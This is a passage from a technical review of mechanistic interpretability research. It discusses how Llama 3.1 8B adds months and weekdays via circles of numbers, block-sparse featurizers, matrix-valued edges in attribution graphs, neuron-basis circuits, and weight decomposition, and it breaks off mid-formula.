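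Having the same shape also doesn't mean that two networks use the same algorithm. They could turn a disc into a circle by different steps, and counting holes wouldn't reveal the difference. The formula for the neurons' inputs narrows the possibilities a lot, since both types start from the same two numbers, but it doesn't cover what happens after the ReLU.

The result favours using groups of neurons as the unit, because two coordinates summarise a whole group and reveal a similarity that measurements of the network's outputs had obscured. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) suggests that what different networks have in common may be the structure of their manifolds. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) used the same account to predict which small input changes would make such a network fail, and found that effective attacks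 target the frequencies the network uses. However, a list of the neurons' frequencies might have led to the same prediction.

The manifold that distinguished the two methods was the surface formed by pairs of numbers at the point where the network combines them. The visible circles in the representations of single numbers couldn't distinguish the methods, because all these networks had them and they were compatible with both. The researchers found the surface by running every possible input through the network, which is feasible for 3,481 pairs but not for ordinary text. They acknowledge that the work covers only modular addition.

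### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues at Goodfire and several universities asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" August is at 240 degrees on a circle of months, so a model that used the circle could rotate 180 degrees from there to reach February, at 60 degrees. Llama instead seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

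The first hint comes from the model's mistakes. Feucht and colleagues tested every starting point with offsets of up to two full cycles. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the sum went past the end of the cycle, counting January and Monday as 1 and midnight as 0:

| Task | Offsets within one cycle | Sum doesn't wrap round | Sum wraps round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
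| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

Only the last column includes offsets of more than one cycle, because these always wrap round. On a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January, because both are the same rotation. Comparing problems that wrap round with those that don't isn't quite fair, because the ones that wrap round also tend to have larger offsets. Even so, accuracy on months was only 68 per cent when the sum was between one and two cycles. The year seems to have a starting point in this model, which a plain rotation wouldn't need.

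To find where the addition happens, the researchers used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small set of directions that carry one variable, such as the starting month. It takes two prompts and replaces the first prompt's coordinates along those directions with the second's:

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

h₁ and h₂ are the two activation vectors, and the columns of R are the directions. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the swap changes the answer as it should. Suppose the first prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. Swapping only the starting month should make the model answer "December", two months after October.

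At the last token of the prompt, the search succeeded on both sides of the MLP in layer 18 (the model has 32 layers). These are the success rates on prompts that the search hadn't trained on:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Ordinary addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

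Just after this MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points. This suggests that the MLP takes in the two inputs and outputs their sum. All four tasks point to the same layer, which is significant because Feucht and colleagues ran a separate search for each one. However, the subspaces have 8 to 16 dimensions, and a successful swap doesn't show what shape the values form inside them.

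The researchers therefore looked for the circle directly, with the kind of probe that Engels and colleagues had used on weekdays and months. At the token that names the month or day, they found the expected circle in layer after layer. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer can be swapped from layer 18. The probe searched only the five leading principal components, so it could have missed a fainter circle. The result makes it unlikely that layer 18 works by rotating the months, but it isn't enough evidence without the other experiments.

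### Swapping sums between months and numbers

If the model computes 14 as an intermediate step to February, that 14 should be interchangeable with the 14 it computes for "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions at layer 18 by swapping the combined subspace for the two tasks.

When they took the sum from "6 + 8 =" and put it into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". On the months task, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. It worked at least 40 per cent of the time on all three calendar tasks.

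The opposite swap is more revealing. The researchers put the internal result of a question about months into an addition prompt, and the model answered with the full sum. A circle of months has only one position for March, so it can't distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, but questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15 depending on the sum. The model produced the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. The extra 100 may arise because calendar sums are always small, so the model leaves the hundreds unspecified. The swap never made the model more likely to name a month.

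The swaps also explained some of the model's mistakes. In 63 per cent of swaps from questions the model answers incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the output was the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In these cases the model apparently adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model does this conversion.

These swaps are the strongest evidence in the paper. They use values the model produced, and they test a prediction for which rotation around a circle of months would give the wrong result. They don't yet show that the model represents the sum on circles.

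### Ten times the natural radius

Earlier work on digits and on the number helix found that models represent numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find such circles in ordinary addition. For a sum n and a period T, the probes predict cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). The researchers tried every period up to 150 and focused on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, and found circles with the shorter of these periods there too.

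This is how six plus August looks on some of those circles, with the circle of months for comparison:

| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° |
| 12 (months) | 240° | 180° | 60° |

The numbers 14 and 4 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so those circles alone can't determine whether the answer is February (for 14) or April (for 4). The two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 20. The model must therefore also use a longer period or some other record of the number's size.

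To test whether the circles affect the model's answers, the researchers set the angle on each one to match a different sum. "Four months after March" gives 7, so changing the angles to those for 6 should turn "July" into "June". Averaged over all prompts, this moved the answers to the intended months, weekdays and hours. The probes were trained only on ordinary addition, so their success on the calendar tasks supports the idea that both use a shared mechanism.

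But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than they are in the model, and even then the results for individual prompts were noisy. Steering worked for most target months with "Seven months after January" but largely failed with "Three months after January". In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study, Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete".

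An intervention this large can dominate the rest of the activation vector and push it far outside its normal range. It shows that later layers respond to these angles in roughly the right way, but not that the circles are enough to determine the answer at their normal size. The swaps between tasks worked without this enlargement, perhaps because they also transferred information that the circles don't contain. The combined subspace for months and addition could have up to 24 dimensions, while the five circles used to steer months cover ten.

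### Twenty-eight neurons

Work on the number helix had not explained how an MLP combines two numbers into a sum. Feucht and colleagues got further by looking at individual neurons in layer 18. They selected those whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace for the sum, using a threshold chosen by eye. This left 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. All the neurons that passed the same threshold for the calendar tasks were among these 28, except one for hours.

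They then switched off either these neurons or all the others in the same layer. The baselines differ slightly from those in the earlier test, and the calendar tasks cover offsets within one cycle:

| Task | Unaltered model | The 28 switched off | Only the 28 left on in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

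The 28 neurons clearly account for most of this layer's contribution to these tasks. The model also has other ways to reach an answer, since guessing would be right for only 8 per cent of months. The addition errors in the last column were mostly on large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

The neurons fall into clusters, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron whose activation repeats every five numbers also writes to the plane of the period-5 circle, and the same pattern holds for the other periods. For each prompt, a cluster's outputs add up to a vector that points roughly at the sum's position on the circle with the same period. The two neurons with period 2 track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just these two made the model more likely to answer with a neighbouring month.

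Llama's neurons are also better suited to this task than the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each one computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The network can therefore directly form products like those in the identity for cos(A + B). For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that depends mostly on the starting value and another that depends mostly on the offset. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs, so this division isn't essential to the mechanism.

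One of these neurons shows why it is hard to separate a lookup table from a computation on circles, because it fits both descriptions: an entry in a table and part of an addition of angles. One of its weighted sums responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The neuron is therefore active for a question such as "six hours after 15:00", much like the lookup-table features in the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its output is also one of the vectors that add up to a position on the circle with period 5.

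### Which circle does the model use?

Goodfire presents the study as a mechanism that "operates over manifolds", while the abstract of *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes the addition as independent of the geometry of months and weekdays. Both descriptions are accurate, because Goodfire is referring to circles of numbers. A circuit diagram that showed Llama rotating the circle of months would be wrong. A diagram that showed it adding positions on several circles of numbers would be about right, though it would still need the neurons to explain how the addition works. This is a reason not to choose a manifold as a unit just because it is easy to see, and a weaker reason not to use manifolds at all.

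The weekdays fit less well. When the researchers swapped sums from weekdays into addition, the numbers came out as if Monday were 5. When they steered with the circles, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Switching off the 28 addition neurons impairs the weekday task, so they are involved, but the account of what they add is incomplete.

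These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed a model's answer by moving the day or month around its circle. They intervened on the token that names the day or month, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token around layer 18. If the model reads the month from its circle and then converts it to a number, moving August to September on the circle will change the answer, even though the addition takes place elsewhere.

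Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found the same division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They shifted the activations by the difference between two average vectors, such as February's minus January's. Shifting the activations at the token for the starting month or the offset had the most effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Shifting those at the last token towards a different answer had the most effect in the last third. The pattern was the same for weekdays and clock times. This supports the explanation by position, but their experiments didn't test whether the other two models also convert months to numbers.

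The stronger claim by Engels and colleagues, that the calendar circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, does not hold for at least Llama 3.1 8B. But they used Mistral 7B and the earlier Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and caution against assuming that other models add in the same way, so Mistral might still add weekdays by rotation.

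## June 2026: blocks of directions as the unit, and what a graph of blocks would need

Feucht and colleagues found the subspaces for months and sums by training on questions whose answers they knew. A graph whose nodes are subspaces would need a way to find them without such labels. In June 2026, researchers at Goodfire proposed a method in *Structuring Sparsity*. Their block-sparse featurizer is a dictionary that divides its directions into small groups, or blocks, and switches each block on or off as a whole. A block spans a subspace, so it could hold a whole circle of weekdays that an ordinary dictionary would break into pieces.

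### Which blocks are on, and where

We can ask whether a variable such as the weekday is present in an activation vector, and what value it has. Sparsity makes sense for presence, because few variables are present at once, but less sense for value, because when values are positions in a plane, most of them need both coordinates.

The Goodfire researchers start from the additive mixture of manifolds and give each manifold a block of its own, so an activation vector is

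x = Σ D_g z_g + noise, summed over the few active blocks

The b columns of D_g span the subspace of block g, and z_g is a list of b coordinates. Each block is usually off. When it is on, its coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere inside a ball. For a fixed dictionary, the most probable explanation of x is then the one that minimises

½ ‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The argument for block sparsity as the right prior for a sum of manifolds is that the penalty depends only on the number of blocks, whatever the coordinates inside them. But the proof uses only the flat subspace around each manifold. It relies on a uniform ball, which contains no curve, so the same penalty would also suit a variable that fills its whole plane.

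Any set of perpendicular axes describes a subspace equally well, so a selection rule that doesn't depend on the axes can use only the norm ‖z_g‖, the length of the coordinate vector. Finding the best set of blocks exactly is computationally intractable in general, and the researchers tried three approximations:

- The vanilla version computes the coordinates with a linear encoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
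- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k largest, but it makes the directions within each block perpendicular and reuses the decoder as the encoder.
- The group lasso version multiplies z_g by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), which removes weak blocks and shortens strong ones without turning them.

None of them applies a ReLU to individual coordinates, because that would confine a block to a wedge of its subspace. For each active block, the norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and the vector D_g z_g gives the input's position on the manifold.

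### Known manifolds and real images

The researchers first built synthetic data by adding up points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block recovered:

| Method | Average R² | After the researchers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| Three block-sparse versions | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
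| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun let the ordinary autoencoder use as many of its best directions as a block contains, so it didn't do worse merely because it had fewer directions to work with. Still, the data came from exactly the process that block-sparse featurizers assume, so they ought to do well.

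SMixAE and MFA are more informative. Both already used multidimensional units, but SMixAE allowed only non-negative coordinates and MFA averaged over subspaces instead of adding them. Correcting these departures from the model brought both much closer to the block-sparse versions, which suggests the choice of prior matters more than architectural details.

Real activations have no ground truth to check against, and reconstruction error can't determine the right block size because larger blocks always reconstruct better. For the vision model DINOv3, the researchers therefore counted the bits needed to transmit an activation: which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. They allowed an error of 20 per cent of the variance, which barely affected image classification or segmentation, but depth estimation required more accuracy.

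Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to identify the active units. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 directions, of which 64 are active. Identifying those 64 takes about 664 bits. If the directions are grouped into 8,192 blocks of four, 16 active blocks also provide 64 coordinates, but identifying the blocks takes only about 164 bits. In DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions.

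This is good evidence on brevity, one of the standards for choosing a unit, but it covers only the activations. A description of a circuit must also include the connections, and grouping doesn't reduce those. Two layers with 24,576 directions each have about 604 million weights between them. Grouping the directions into blocks of six leaves 16.8 million pairs of blocks, but each pair has 36 weights, so the total is the same.

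The researchers also tested whether blocks correspond to anything useful. They rendered twelve objects under a moving sun and found that one block's norm followed the brightness and another block tracked the shadows, regardless of the object. In the image generator SDXL, setting a block for pretzels to different values that the model itself had produced changed the pretzels' shape. To move through such a block in an orderly way, they had to fit a separate map to the points inside it, because the block specifies the subspace but not the curve within it.

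### The curve detectors again

InceptionV1 was a better test because researchers already knew that its curve-detecting neurons, like Gorton's dictionary features, tile the orientations. The Goodfire researchers trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 dimensions and showed the network synthetic curves at every angle. A single block was active throughout, and its output traced one closed loop.

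The loop isn't a plain circle. The researchers broke it down into waves, as Gurnee and colleagues had done with the counting curve. The first three account for 89 per cent of the variance:

| Turns round its plane as the curve rotates once | Share of variance | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 360° |
| 2 | 18% | 180° |
| 3 | 12% | 120° |

The second wave may explain an old observation that some families of curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Describing the waves is an advance over listing detectors, since nobody had described them before. The researchers describe the neurons as reading from the manifold, but the evidence shows only that the neurons and the block respond to the same curves in compatible ways. The experiment doesn't follow the block's output into the next layer, so it revises the account of the representation but not of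 the circuit.

The waves also complicate the finding that blocks typically use few dimensions. Fel and colleagues gave DINOv3 blocks up to 16 dimensions and report that the average block used about three and that blocks rarely used more than four. Their measure, stable rank, is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. If each wave in the curve block divides its variance equally between the two axes of its plane, the strongest direction has 29.5 per cent of the total and the stable rank is about 3.4. But the three waves span six dimensions, so a block limited to three or four would lose part of the curve.

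### Blocks in language models

All these experiments used vision models. The Goodfire researchers suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language would fit poorly, much as single directions fit manifolds poorly. They expect hierarchical structure and structure that unfolds over time to need other units.

Dalili and Mahdavi nevertheless built a close counterpart for language models, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, which also keeps the groups with the largest norms. A training penalty on each group's combined encoder and decoder, D_g E_g, discourages the group from using more dimensions than it needs. They prove that in an idealised case with only one feature, the best solution assigns the whole feature to one group. The proof doesn't extend to several features at once.

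They trained it on GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six directions, 20 of them active per token, and compared it with three ordinary dictionaries of the same total width. This table shows the best of the three on each measure:

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the model's predictions | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
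| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifies the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score of automatic explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when a feature that should respond to, for example, every word starting with S responds weakly or not at all to some of them because other features respond instead. Cutting the groups from six directions to two raised family absorption from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, so most of that advantage depends on group size.

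In the test of family members, a simple classifier predicted which member a text mentioned, such as which weekday, from either one group or up to six ordinary features. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the features that best detected weekdays in general. This rule disfavors a feature for Tuesday alone, which is exactly what the classifier would need, so the comparison probably understates what ordinary dictionaries contain.

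The groups also affect the model's output. In Mistral 7B, removing the month group's subspace from the activations lowered the probability that the next word would be a month from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. Adding the group's direction to the activations on other prompts raised it from 5.6 to as much as 78.7 per cent. But these interventions only change how likely the model is to output any month. They don't move the activation from March to April, and a circuit-level account of calendar arithmetic would have to explain that move.

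A group can also hold several variables, and one variable can be spread across several groups. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the subspace. In Mistral 7B, a single group contains the full ring of months, but eight groups respond to month names, and the two largest supply 67 per cent of their combined activity. The months are still much less scattered than in the ordinary dictionary, where the 12 main month features supplied only 28 per cent.

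### Blocks split manifolds too

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, August 2026) tested the Grassmannian version on 64 lines and 64 curved manifolds. Blocks recovered 77 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 36 per cent for single features of an ordinary dictionary and at most 65 per cent for features grouped after training. When some variables tended to occur together, the grouped features' share fell to 59 per cent, but the blocks were unaffected.

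Some manifolds still split, almost always between two blocks. Which ones split varied across the ten training runs, and each manifold ended up in a single block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even when it matched the number of variables.

The two blocks in each split hold nearly perpendicular parts of a curve, whereas tiling in ordinary dictionaries divides it into neighbouring stretches. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to learn the same manifold at about the same time, and then each specialised in what the other missed. They say they don't fully understand why. Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, stops two blocks that overlap too much from being active together and eventually gives the manifold to the one that wins more often. This raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77 to 90 per cent.

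Fixed block sizes cause the opposite problem, because a three-dimensional block can absorb up to three unrelated single directions. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions. But training put features in blocks of the wrong size and couldn't move them later, and all four selection rules they tried failed.

Labels can help in finding blocks. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used outlines of objects in images to guide the training of 75 blocks for DINOv3. A language model judged whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block shared a specific meaning. It judged that they did in 93.4 per cent of cases, against 67.9 per cent for a block-sparse featurizer trained with the same labels but without GGF's starting point and adaptive weighting. Some of the benefit extended to kinds of object left out of the guidance.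 However, using labels gives up part of the advantage of finding features without them.

### From a number to a matrix

Suppose that blocks worked perfectly and every node in an attribution graph were one block. In existing graphs, an edge is a single number, as Ameisen and colleagues defined it. In the form that *CLT-Forge* uses, the weight between two features is

w = e · (J d)

where d is the direction that the source feature writes, e is the direction that the target feature reads, and J is a matrix that combines all the routes between them, with the nonlinear parts frozen.

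A block writes along b directions and reads along b directions. Replacing d with the source's matrix D and e with the target's encoder matrix E gives

M = E J D

which has b rows and b columns. If the source block has coordinates z, it contributes the vector Mz to the target. With b = 1, this reduces to the ordinary edge. In the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, a block that passes the selection keeps its coordinates unchanged apart from fixed offsets or scales, so contributions from different sources simply add up. In the group lasso version, each block's shrinkage depends on its norm, so an analyst would have to freeze that as well.

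Take the weekday circle, with Monday at (1, 0), and an edge that moves the day forward by two. M is a rotation of 102.9 degrees and sends Monday to Wednesday. But training chose the axes inside each block arbitrarily. If another training run had turned the target's axes, the dictionary would reconstruct every activation just as well, and the same edge would look different:

| Turn of the target's axes | First row of M | Second row of M | Wednesday's coordinates |
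|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.22, −0.97 | 0.97, −0.22 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| 12.9° | 0, −1 | 1, 0 | (0, 1) |
| 102.9° | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 0) |

No entry of M means anything on its own, and even the angle of the rotation depends on the axes. An analyst who read the entries in the last row might conclude that the model copies the day unchanged. The analyst can see "two days later" only by knowing where the days lie in both blocks.

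The Goodfire researchers deal with arbitrary axes by using the principal components of a block's output. This works for the InceptionV1 curve to the extent that its waves have different strengths, but not for seven evenly spaced days, because they vary equally in every direction of the plane.

Some properties of M don't depend on the axes, including its singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors along its own main axes. A rotation has singular values of 1 and 1, while an edge that only passes on how close the day is to the weekend has one that is zero. A graph of blocks could therefore show, without labels, whether an edge carries the whole position or only one direction of it. A reader could also compare two edges between the same pair of blocks. If one moves the day forward by two and the other by five, their rotations differ by 154.3 degrees, or three days, whatever the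 axes, although the direction of that difference is ambiguous if the axes can also be mirrored.

### What the norm leaves out

The simplest way to keep the existing format would be to label each edge with the norm of Mz. For the rotation, this is 1 for every day of the week. It is also 1 if the edge moves the day back by two, which sends Monday to Saturday instead of Wednesday. The norm therefore shows that the weekday matters to the answer, but not which weekday the answer is.

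The norms of contributions also don't add. Suppose two sources contribute to the same target block, one pointing at Monday and the other at Thursday, each with a norm of 1. Their sum has a norm of 0.445 because they mostly cancel. Weakening the Monday contribution by a tenth lowers this norm by 2.5 per cent but turns the summed vector by 13 degrees, a quarter of the angle between adjacent days. Pruning edges by their effect on the norm could therefore remove the ones that determine the answer.

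An analyst could instead measure each contribution along the direction of the sum. These numbers add up to the target's norm, but they are 0.22 for both sources and again omit the perpendicular parts that set the angle. Any single number per edge leaves something out, and a better choice would depend on what the next step uses.

Attention scores are easier, because the score is already a single number. The contribution of two blocks to it is

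z₁ᵀ (D₁ᵀ W_QK D₂) z₂

which doesn't change when the axes turn. For the head that looks back two months, the matrix in brackets has four entries in place of the table of 144. Blocks would be most useful for steps like this, where the model compares two positions and an analyst wants to know the rule for all of them.

A matrix still describes only a fixed linear step, so it can't describe adding a variable number of days. A block also doesn't show which operation the model applies to it. Even if a block perfectly captured the months in Llama 3.1 8B, the model would still do the addition elsewhere.

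### Attempts that come close

Block-sparse featurizers reconstruct activations, so they can't yet replace an MLP layer as a transcoder does. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a crosscoder with blocks to compare two vision models. One block often used some coordinates for a variable found only in the first model and others for an unrelated variable found only in the second, a problem that single directions don't have. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer. A crosscoder that spans the layers of one model might have the same fault, with one node representing different variables at different depths.

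Researchers at Anthropic approached the problem from the side of the computation in 2025. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replaced an MLP layer with

Σ φ(e·x − c) U V x

where each term applies its own linear map, UV, to the residual stream and is active only on some inputs. They wanted to avoid lookup-table features such as the one for 6 + 9. In principle, seven such maps, one for each number of days, could rotate the weekday circle by every amount, where a lookup table needs 49 entries. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a given sparsity, the smallest mixtures reconstructed a layer's output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

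Lindsey and colleagues also added the maps to attribution graphs by labelling each edge with the maps that carried it. Some maps performed recognisable operations, while others seemed redundant, such as a "France" map that carried the influence of a "France" feature on a "Paris" feature. The nodes were still single directions, so each edge was still a single number. Using blocks as the nodes at both ends of an edge would produce the matrix edges derived above, but no published work up to November 2026 appears to have done this or otherwise traced a circuit with blocks as its nodes.

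Huang and Hahn (2025) came closest to a plan for a graph of blocks in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They divided the whole residual stream into perpendicular subspaces, rotating it until each activation had close neighbours within every subspace and merging subspaces that shared too much information. They then swapped subspaces between prompts in GPT-2, on tasks with known circuits. On a scale where 1 means one subspace accounts for the entire effect, the average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division.

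Huang and Hahn proposed connecting these subspaces through the model's weights to form "subspace circuits" that would apply to every input, but left this for future work. Their subspaces never overlap, so in GPT-2 the dimensions add up to 768, while Dalili and Mahdavi's groups have 32 times as many in total. Each of Huang and Hahn's subspaces must therefore hold many features, which works best if those features rarely occur together.

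In an online discussion of *Structuring Sparsity*, one reader welcomed the move to subspaces but objected that a block is still an approximation fitted to activations. The reader wanted a method that finds the manifold in the weights.

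## 2026: neurons, weights and grouped nodes as rival units

A block replaces the single direction with a larger unit. In 2026, other researchers who had doubts about dictionary features turned to the model's own neurons, pieces of its weights, or groups of nodes that a program assembles from a finished graph. None of these three units is a manifold, so evidence against dictionary features does not by itself support using manifolds as the unit of analysis.

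### Back to neurons

The case against neurons rested partly on comparisons of circuit size. Marks and colleagues, for example, found that circuits for subject–verb agreement needed far more neurons than features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline by treating the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as its neurons. Each entry is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. A neuron's activation comes one step earlier, just after the nonlinear function. That function acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage the model to align meaningful quantities with neurons.

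They returned to the same benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark has four sentence templates, ranging from "The parents" to "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they used 300 pairs of prompts to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. In one test, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, which should preserve the model's preference for the right verb. In the other, they replaced the activations inside the circuit, which should destroy that preference. Using neuron activations instead of layer outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

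A different way of choosing the neurons closed the remaining gap. The usual score, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. RelP, or relevance patching, needs only one:

score = (change in the neuron's activation) × (gradient in a linearised model)

The linearised model freezes attention patterns and normalisation, much as an attribution graph does, and splits credit equally between two quantities wherever the model multiplies them. With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly. The resulting circuit is as sparse as one made of autoencoder features and has no error nodes.

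The circuit is more complicated than its neuron count suggests. The attention heads keep running throughout, so the circuit covers only part of the mechanism. Its connections are also far from sparse, since Arora and colleagues, starting from 1,000 neurons, needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80 per cent of the verb preference.

They also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to the groups Anthropic had found with transcoder features in another model. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. This is good evidence that neurons can represent recognisable steps, but the readable circuit contains fewer than a tenth of the neurons the method selected.

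A neuron's activation is still a single number, so a graph of neurons represents the weekday circle no better than a graph of dictionary features does.

In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reported that graphs built with the two methods often share nodes. It calls a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such features were generally uncommon in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of Gemma models, they accounted for 57.9 per cent of feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 82.8 per cent at 27 billion.

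One argument for treating the manifold as the unit is that any particular tiling is arbitrary, because nine detectors would cover the week as well as seven. The measured overlap between features and neurons weakens this argument. A detector that coincides with a neuron isn't arbitrary, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. But these measurements cover features in general, not specifically those that tile a known curve. The best-understood curve, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also forms in early layers, where fewer features coincide with neurons.

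The study suggests that neuron features may be the only structure transcoders learn consistently, but its counts support this only in part. With 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, but only 10,500 of those were neuron features. These neuron features still accounted for most of the matched features' activity.

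Transcoders also remain better than neurons at picking out narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature was responding to the phrase itself in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron in almost none. However, neurons preserve the model's predictions better once a trained linear map corrects their combined output.

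### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers behind *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, has described a hypothetical model whose units cannot be identified from its activations. The model represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, whose axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a particular combination of these attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute such as furriness, for example to infer that an animal in the room may be bad for people with allergies. Circuits about houses or economies might also use the size direction.

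The animals and the attributes are all ordinary one-dimensional features, and a later layer can read any of them with a linear map. But there are two ways to write the same activation vector:

x = Σ aᵢ Aᵢ (a sum over animals) = Σ bⱼ Bⱼ (a sum over attributes)

Using both sums at once would count everything twice, so an analyst who draws a graph has to choose:

| Nodes in the graph | Edges into a circuit about elephants | Edges into a circuit about size |
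|---|---|---|
| Animals | about 1 | up to 1,000 |
| Attributes | 50 | 1 |

A dictionary could contain all 1,050 directions and give each sum half the weight, but then every circuit would look complicated. The elephant circuit would get half its input from the elephant node and the other half from fifty attributes.

A graph for a single prompt would show only part of this. If the prompt mentions only an elephant, the size circuit looks simple, with one edge from the elephant node. The analyst would need prompts about many animals to discover that the circuit responds to size.

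Some readers objected that if an elephant is only a sum of attributes, then the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just a common combination. They also said such a model couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq agreed that an elephant always comes with attributes, and that the model can't give a rabbit arbitrary values for them. But the model can still represent a rabbit with a few extra attributes, and circuits that store facts about rabbits would still respond. Bushnaq also replied that some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and that describing them in terms of fifty attributes would make them very hard to recognise. This is a good reply as far as explaining circuits goes, but Bushnaq offered only a guess that real models work this way.

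The weekday circle could raise the same problem if one circuit looks up facts about Tuesday and another checks for the weekend. Treating the whole plane as one node would avoid the choice between days and coordinates, and a 50-dimensional block could do the same for the animals. The graph would then have to show which direction each circuit reads from the block, and that information is in the weights.

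### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq proposed dividing the weights into simple circuits first, then inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims to find components that add up to the model's weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed only a few at a time. In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, led by researchers at Goodfire, applied an improved version of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

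The method approximates each weight matrix W by a sum of pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

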